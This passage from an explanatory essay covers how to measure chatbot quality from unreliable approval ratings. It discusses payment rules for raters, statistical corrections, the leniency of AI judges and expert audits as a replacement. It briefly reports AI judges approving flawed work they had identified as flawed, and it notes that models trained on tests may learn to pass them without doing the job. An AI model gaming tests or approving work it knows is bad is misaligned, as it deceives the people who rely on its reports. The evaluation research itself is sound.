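This argument fits Anthropic's finding that testers caught fewer dangerous commands after 50 prompts, but a trial that varied the number of requests would test it much better.

Asking less often could make social pressure worse. An employee who gives one of 5,000 ratings has little influence on a launch, but if the company asks her to approve the whole release, refusing could delay her colleagues' work by months. The approval rate also can no longer be compared with earlier rates, because a filter that sends raters riskier items should lower it even if nothing else changes.

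### Paying raters for the right kind of agreement

Paid raters will read more carefully if doing so earns them more. A bonus for catching planted items gives them that incentive, but experts have to prepare the items. *Peer prediction* doesn't need planted items because it bases each rater's pay on how her answers relate to those of other raters.

The simplest version, which *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) calls output agreement, pays a rater when she gives the same answer as someone else. Suppose 80% of a chatbot's answers are good and two attentive raters judge them honestly. They agree 86% of the time. If both say "good" to everything, they agree 100% of the time without reading anything. If only one does this, they still agree 80% of the time, so that rater gives up very little pay to avoid all the work.

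Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, removed this reward by subtracting the agreement that the raters would have reached anyway:

pay = agreement on a shared item − agreement expected from their answers to other items

In an example adapted from *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016), two raters both call a shared answer good. On other items, the first rater said "bad" once, while the second said "bad" once and "good" once. The first rater's "bad" matches one of the second's two answers, so the expected agreement is 0.5. Each rater gets 1 for agreeing on the shared answer, minus the expected agreement, for a score of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If both had said "good" to everything, the expected agreement would be 1 and they would score 0.

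If the raters make their mistakes independently, the average payment works out to

2 × J₁ × J₂ × q(1 − q)

where J₁ and J₂ are the two raters' Youden's indices and q is again the share of good answers. The honest pair above earns 0.18 per item, and anyone with a J of zero earns nothing on average, however often she agrees with others.

Under this formula, a careful rater's pay depends on her colleague. If she is paired with the agreeable rater, she earns only about 0.01, so she has little reason to read when everyone else is rubber-stamping. Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that this problem disappears if there is some chance, however small, that a reliable and honest reviewer has judged the same item. But if the chance is tiny, the payments have to be very large to make reading worthwhile.

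The pay also shrinks as quality improves. When 97% of answers are good, the honest pair earns 0.03 points per item instead of 0.18, so the company would have to pay more than five times as much per point to give them the same reason to read. Their pay on any one item would then depend far more on luck than on care.

Scales with more than two marks need a further change. If one rater gives an essay four out of five, another is more likely than usual to give it a four or a five. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, both raters could earn more by agreeing to report every four as a five, which is the inflation a company wants to prevent. Shnayder and colleagues examined 325,523 marks that students on online courses had given each other. The condition that rules out this strategy held for only about a third of the questions with three possible marks, and for none of those with more.

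Their *correlated agreement* rule fixes this by paying for any two marks that occur together more often than chance, so a four and a five can count as agreement. It then subtracts the same score calculated from unrelated items. No strategy earns more on average than honest reporting, and every strategy that ignores the work earns less. The rule needs only two raters and three items, but the company has to know which marks tend to occur together, or estimate this from many ratings.

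Some raters may still have no reason to separate adjacent marks. *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021) explains that honest reporting is strictly the best strategy only if no two marks have the same pattern of correlations. If fours and fives both tend to occur with the same marks, a rater loses nothing by reporting every four as a five.

These payment rules all assume that raters care only about money and effort, so they can help with inattention but not with guilt. An employer who doesn't want to harm a freelancer may gladly give up a small bonus, and a member of the public who presses thumbs up isn't paid at all.

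Raters can also earn the bonus by agreeing on something other than quality, such as length. Experiments have produced conflicting results on how often raters settle on such shortcuts. One proposed solution is to check a random share of their answers against known answers. Dasgupta and Ghosh consider this too wasteful if it is the only incentive, but a company that already plants items to measure J could also use them to catch raters who have agreed on a shortcut.

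## Correcting the scores or replacing the raters

Better questions and bonuses improve only the ratings a company collects from now on, and it may already have millions of old ones. If it knows how often its raters approve good answers and how often they approve bad ones, it can try to estimate quality from the approvals it already has.

### Working backwards from approval

An approval score equals f + J × q, where f is the false approval rate and q is the share of good answers. Rearranging this gives

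share of good answers = (approval score − f) / J

This is the *Rogan–Gladen correction*, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for AI judges. The agreeable rater, with an f of 95% and a J of 0.04, approves 97.8% of chatbot A's answers. The correction gives (0.978 − 0.95) / 0.04, or 70%, which is the true value.

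However, dividing by 0.04 multiplies any error in the approval score by 25. A chance shift of one percentage point in approval would lower the estimate to 45% or raise it to 95%. Errors in f also change the estimate, which would be 40% if a test with planted answers had put the false approval rate at 97% instead of 95%.

The company in the audit has the same problem. With 97% approval and the error rates from its first round of planted answers, the correction gives (0.97 − 0.88) / 0.105, or about 86%. This is close to the experts' figure of 85%, but its margin of error is about 15 points, mostly because 400 planted answers are too few to measure the raters' error rates precisely. The experts' check of 400 random answers has a margin of only 3.5 points, so the company would do better to ignore the thumbs and use the experts' figure.

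The correction works much better when J is high. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used it with a classifier that recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs of review items and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. Its J was 0.84, so an error of one point in the observed share moves the corrected share by only 1.2 points. The correction also needs enough positive and negative labels. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) had only three negative labels for one dataset, and three of the four corrected figures came out below zero.

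No formula can help if the score never records a failure. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied their company's ordering assistant for a coffee brand. An automatic check passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in them. In a set of 220 conversations, an AI judge noted suspected bugs in 125, and the check passed all 125 because it looked only for crashes and broken fixed rules. A company should therefore look for comments that its score doesn't reflect before it abandons old ratings.

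### Why corrected comparisons can be worse

Correcting the scores doesn't help to choose between two versions if raters treat both alike. Dividing both scores by the same J scales the gap between them and the noise by the same factor, so the order of the versions and the strength of the evidence stay the same.

If raters don't treat the versions alike, the correction can do harm. The agreeable rater approves 99% of the answers from C, the flattering chatbot, whether they are good or bad. A company that used the error rates it had measured on other chatbots would calculate (0.99 − 0.95) / 0.04 = 1 and conclude that all of C's answers are good, when only 60% are.

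*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a similar failure with an AI judge and two models answering biology questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the judge's raw scores put it 12.7 points behind. The judge had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's. Correcting both scores with the same error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval that excluded zero. Using separate error rates for each model removed most of the bias, but the interval then ran from −64 to +53 points.

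The same thing can happen when a company corrects this year's model's scores using error rates measured on last year's model. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) compared AI judges' verdicts on code fixes with test results. Across 20 pairs of older and newer coding agents, the judges' raw scores misstated the difference between the agents by an average of 3.8 points. Correcting the newer agent's score with error rates measured on the older one increased the average error to 19.5 points.

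A safer method, called *prediction-powered inference*, starts from a sample that experts have checked and uses the ratings only to adjust it:

estimate = experts' share of good answers + λ × (approval of all answers − approval of the checked sample)

The weight λ depends on how well ratings track quality and shrinks towards zero as J does, so useless ratings leave the experts' figure almost unchanged. In Fiedler's biology example, this method correctly put Gemma ahead but exaggerated its lead.

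The ratings may add very little, though. If ρ is the correlation between a rating and the answer's true quality, even an unlimited supply of ratings makes each expert label worth at most 1/(1 − ρ²) expert labels without ratings. At the audited company ρ is about 0.22, so the ratings make 400 expert labels worth about 420. If the company's raters had the attentive rater's error rates, the 400 labels would be worth about 840.

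### Comparing raters with one another

Some methods need no expert labels. The simplest subtracts each rater's average from her scores. A five from someone who averages 4.8 counts as +0.2, while a five from someone who averages 3.9 counts as +1.1. This removes constant leniency, as long as each rater judges a random mix of candidates. If one rater sees only A and another sees only B, both candidates average zero even if one is better.

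A rater who gives everything a five gets a centred score of zero every time, so centring recovers no information from her scores. Some companies also divide by each rater's standard deviation, which can amplify noise. If a rater rejects 3% of answers at random, each rejection becomes a score of −5.7, making it one of the most influential ratings in the data. Centring also can't remove a preference that raters share, such as a liking for flattery.

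The *Dawid–Skene model*, from 1979, instead estimates each rater's error rates from answers that other raters also judged. It assumes that raters make mistakes independently of each other among good answers, and likewise among bad ones. A program starts with a guess about which answers are good, often the majority view, and uses it to estimate each rater's true and false approval rates. It then updates the guess, giving more weight to reliable raters, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls the model a workhorse of crowdsourcing.

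It relies on the same agreement beyond chance that Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment rule rewards. Under the model, the covariance between two raters' approvals, which measures this extra agreement, is

J₁ × J₂ × q(1 − q)

The covariance is 0.118 for two attentive raters judging A and 0.00034 for two agreeable ones. The agreeable pair would both need to judge the same 32,000 or so answers to have an 80% chance of detecting any agreement beyond chance. If every J is zero, the covariance is zero whatever the share of good answers, so the model has no agreement beyond chance to estimate from.

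Raters who share a bias agree more often than chance because of that bias. If they all like flattery, the model may divide the answers into flattering and plain ones and label the flattering ones good. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, prove that if raters' errors can depend on one another in any way, their votes are compatible with every share of good answers from 0% to 100%. Good and bad answers might attract the same pattern of votes, and the votes can't rule this out.

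A little outside knowledge narrows the range. If the audited company knows only that its raters reject at least 12% of bad answers, a 97% approval rate means at least 75% of answers are good.

### AI judges can be agreeable too

A company might replace its raters with an AI model, which doesn't get tired or feel guilty. Anthropic's classifier caught many more dangerous commands than Anthropic's paid testers did. But other AI judges have approved nearly everything.

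In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. Each model then judged the feedback from all 14. Human experts had labelled the feedback from six of the models, and labelling five of those sets took about 200 hours. Most judges approved more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback, so J was below 0.25. About a quarter of the invalid items were missed by all 14 judges.

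About 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a judge that approved everything would have been right 92.5% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected 53.5% of invalid feedback and approved 83.8% of valid feedback. It was right only about 82% of the time, but its J of 0.37 was well above the other judges'.

These tests are from October 2025, and many of the models were already old. Results from 2026 tests are mixed. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) had GPT-5.3-Codex judge its own formal descriptions of programming problems, and compared its verdicts with concrete test cases. Li's judges saw a description of a software bug and a proposed fix, but didn't run the code.

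| Judge | Published | Good work approved | Bad work approved | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most of the 14 models (Jain and colleagues) | October 2025 | over 96% | over 75% | below 0.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Jain and colleagues) | October 2025 | 84% | 47% | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex (*Verus-SpecGym*) | May 2026 | 92% | 26% | 0.67 |
| GPT-5 mini (Li) | September 2026 | 87% | 66% | 0.21 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (Li) | September 2026 | 90% | 66% | 0.25 |
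| GPT-6 Sol (Li) | September 2026 | 78% | 40% | 0.38 |

The tasks differ too much for the table to show a trend. Li's figures are medians over 35 coding agents, and the results varied widely between agents. GPT-6 Sol approved 2% of one agent's failed fixes and 69% of another's. All three judges tended to approve more failed fixes from the more capable agents, even on the same bugs, perhaps because better agents make more convincing mistakes. Li describes the link with capability only as an association, and the tests used as the standard can be wrong, but it suggests that a judge's J may fall as the models it judges improve.

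Not all AI judges are lenient. In *OSReward* (July 2026), AI judges of computer-use agents wrongly accepted work three times as often as they wrongly rejected it, but GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku were on the strict side. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (March 2026) found that Claude 4.5 often approved no more than about 7% of faulty programs but rejected many correct ones.

In July 2026, *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* reported that Claude Opus 4.6, with reasoning switched on, rejected 83.2% of falsified definitions, fewer than the other models tested. The model had often written down exactly what was missing from a definition and then accepted it anyway, much like the employers who noticed bad work and gave it five stars.

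### Vetoes, panels and regression

Jain and colleagues combined the 14 judges to try to improve their results. They measured each method's error as the difference between its estimate of a model's share of valid feedback and the human figure. A majority vote reduced the worst error from 17.6 points for a single judge to 14.8. Much of the remaining error came from missing or badly formatted verdicts, and repairing these reduced the worst error to 4.8.

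A *minority veto* did better. It marks feedback as invalid if at least four of the 14 judges reject it, and its worst error was 2.8 points. However, the researchers needed human labels to find that four worked best, and they appear to have chosen it using the same six models they used to measure the error.

The veto also remained poor at detecting invalid feedback. It approved 95.5% of valid items and rejected only 30.9% of invalid ones, for a J of 0.26. Its estimates were close because the valid items it wrongly rejected roughly balanced the invalid ones it missed. If only 70% of a new model's feedback were valid and these rates stayed the same, the veto's estimate would be about 88%.

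Their *regression correction* applies the equation behind Rogan–Gladen to all the judges at once. Each of the 14 judges gives each of the 14 models an approval score, 196 in total. The program searches for the 14 shares of valid feedback and 28 error rates that best fit these scores while staying close to the human figures where they exist.

Without any human labels, the worst error was 15.8 points, which again shows that agreement among biased judges can't reveal their bias. Labels for one model's feedback made the method about as good as the veto, and labels for five cut the error to 1.2 points. Comparing that figure with the veto's 2.8 slightly favors the regression. Calibrating on five of the six labelled models leaves only one to predict, so 1.2 is the average of six single errors, whereas 2.8 was the veto's worst error out of six. The method also assumes that a judge has the same error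 rates for every model, which Li's results contradict for newer judges.

Adding more judges helps less than one might expect, because they make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. With k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the number of independent votes is roughly

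k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Here φ was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Nine independent judges would have reached about 94%. Dawid–Skene and weighted voting closed at most 11% of such gaps between actual and independent accuracy, even with access to the correct answers.

Most of Kohli's judges were no longer the newest models, but *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (September 2026) found that errors by leading models from different companies had a correlation of 0.42 on one benchmark. The correlation was only 0.07 between a leading model and a freely downloadable one. A panel that mixes the two kinds may therefore be worth trying, although the downloadable judges were less accurate.

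### Measuring what happened

When work has observable results, a company may not need raters' opinions. It can run a program's tests or count how many customers come back with the same problem, and neither measure depends on anyone's willingness to reject work.

Automatic tests also make errors, and sometimes they reject good work rather than approve bad work. *VerifierBench* (October 2026) had 19 models, including GPT-6 Astra, write programs to check the work of AI agents. The programs rejected 79–96% of invalid solutions but accepted only 21–70% of valid ones. A company should therefore check its tests with planted good and bad work, as it would check its raters. A model trained to pass the tests may also learn to pass them without doing the job, since passing is another proxy objective.

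Later reversals, such as refunds or changes that developers undo, are harder to fake but rare and slow to appear. If developers undo 3% of one version's changes within a month and 2% of another's, the company needs about 3,800 changes from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It also has to track both versions' changes for the same length of time, or the newer version will look better because developers have had less time to find its faults.

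Expert audits of a random sample are usually the best replacement when there is no clear outcome to measure. Experts also disagree with each other. In one dataset that Li used, two experts judged the same 84 attempts by web agents and agreed on 89.3% of them. But a company can have the experts discuss their disagreements, which is impractical for millions of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

### Keeping approval in a smaller role

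A weak approval score can still serve as a veto. The company could require every new version to pass an expert audit and also hold back any version whose approval falls by two points. High approval would never count in a version's favour, so flattering users would not help it pass. With a J of 0.105, a two-point fall corresponds to about 19 more bad answers in every hundred, so the veto would catch only a severe drop in quality or a change that users dislike for another reason.

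Approval can also break ties between versions that the experts can't separate. This is safer than adding it to a training reward, as Meta's experience with hearts showed. If a company combines approval with audited quality in one ranking, it shouldn't first rescale the two to the same spread. C leads B by only 0.4 points in approval but trails it by 30 in quality, and rescaling would make the two gaps look equally important.

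### Deciding whether the score is worth keeping

The company should start with the interval for J, because the estimate alone may be luck. If the interval includes zero, the company should stop relying on the score, unless a few more planted answers could cheaply show whether J is above zero. If J is clearly positive, the choice between correcting the scores and having experts relabel a sample depends on what the relabeling would cost. Fiedler treats J, and any difference in J between models, as warning signs and doesn't give a pass mark.

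The audited company's earlier aim was an 80% chance of detecting a rise in good answers from 85% to 90%. Experts who made no mistakes would have to check about 680 answers per version to achieve this. The table shows what correcting the scores would require instead for the audited raters under their usual conditions, for the same raters in private, and for the attentive rater.

| J | Ratings needed per version | Bias that would hide the improvement | Expert checks needed to detect that bias |
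|---|---|---|---|
| 0.105 | 15,600 | 3.5 points | 7,800 |
| 0.35 | 3,900 | 12 points | 1,700 |
| 0.75 | 1,400 | 25 points | 340 |

The bias is how much more readily raters would have to approve the old version's bad answers than the new version's. The last column is how many of the old version's answers experts would have to check to find enough bad ones for the comparison. They would have to check 50% more answers from the new version, because fewer of its answers are bad.

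If the company assumes that raters treat both versions alike, it can choose between ratings and expert checks on price alone. Ratings are cheaper if an expert check costs more than about 23 ratings at a J of 0.105, about six at 0.35, or about two at 0.75. But if the company has to test that assumption, doing so at the two lower values of J takes more expert work than having the experts compare the versions. In that case, for a decision that matters, the company should pay for the relabelling and not use the approval score.

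A J of 0.35 may still be good enough to narrow ten versions to three for experts to judge, if missing a slightly better version would do little harm. With a J of 0.75, the company can use the ratings themselves and check occasionally for bias. In both cases, it should do these calculations with the lower end of J's interval and measure J again whenever the model changes substantially.
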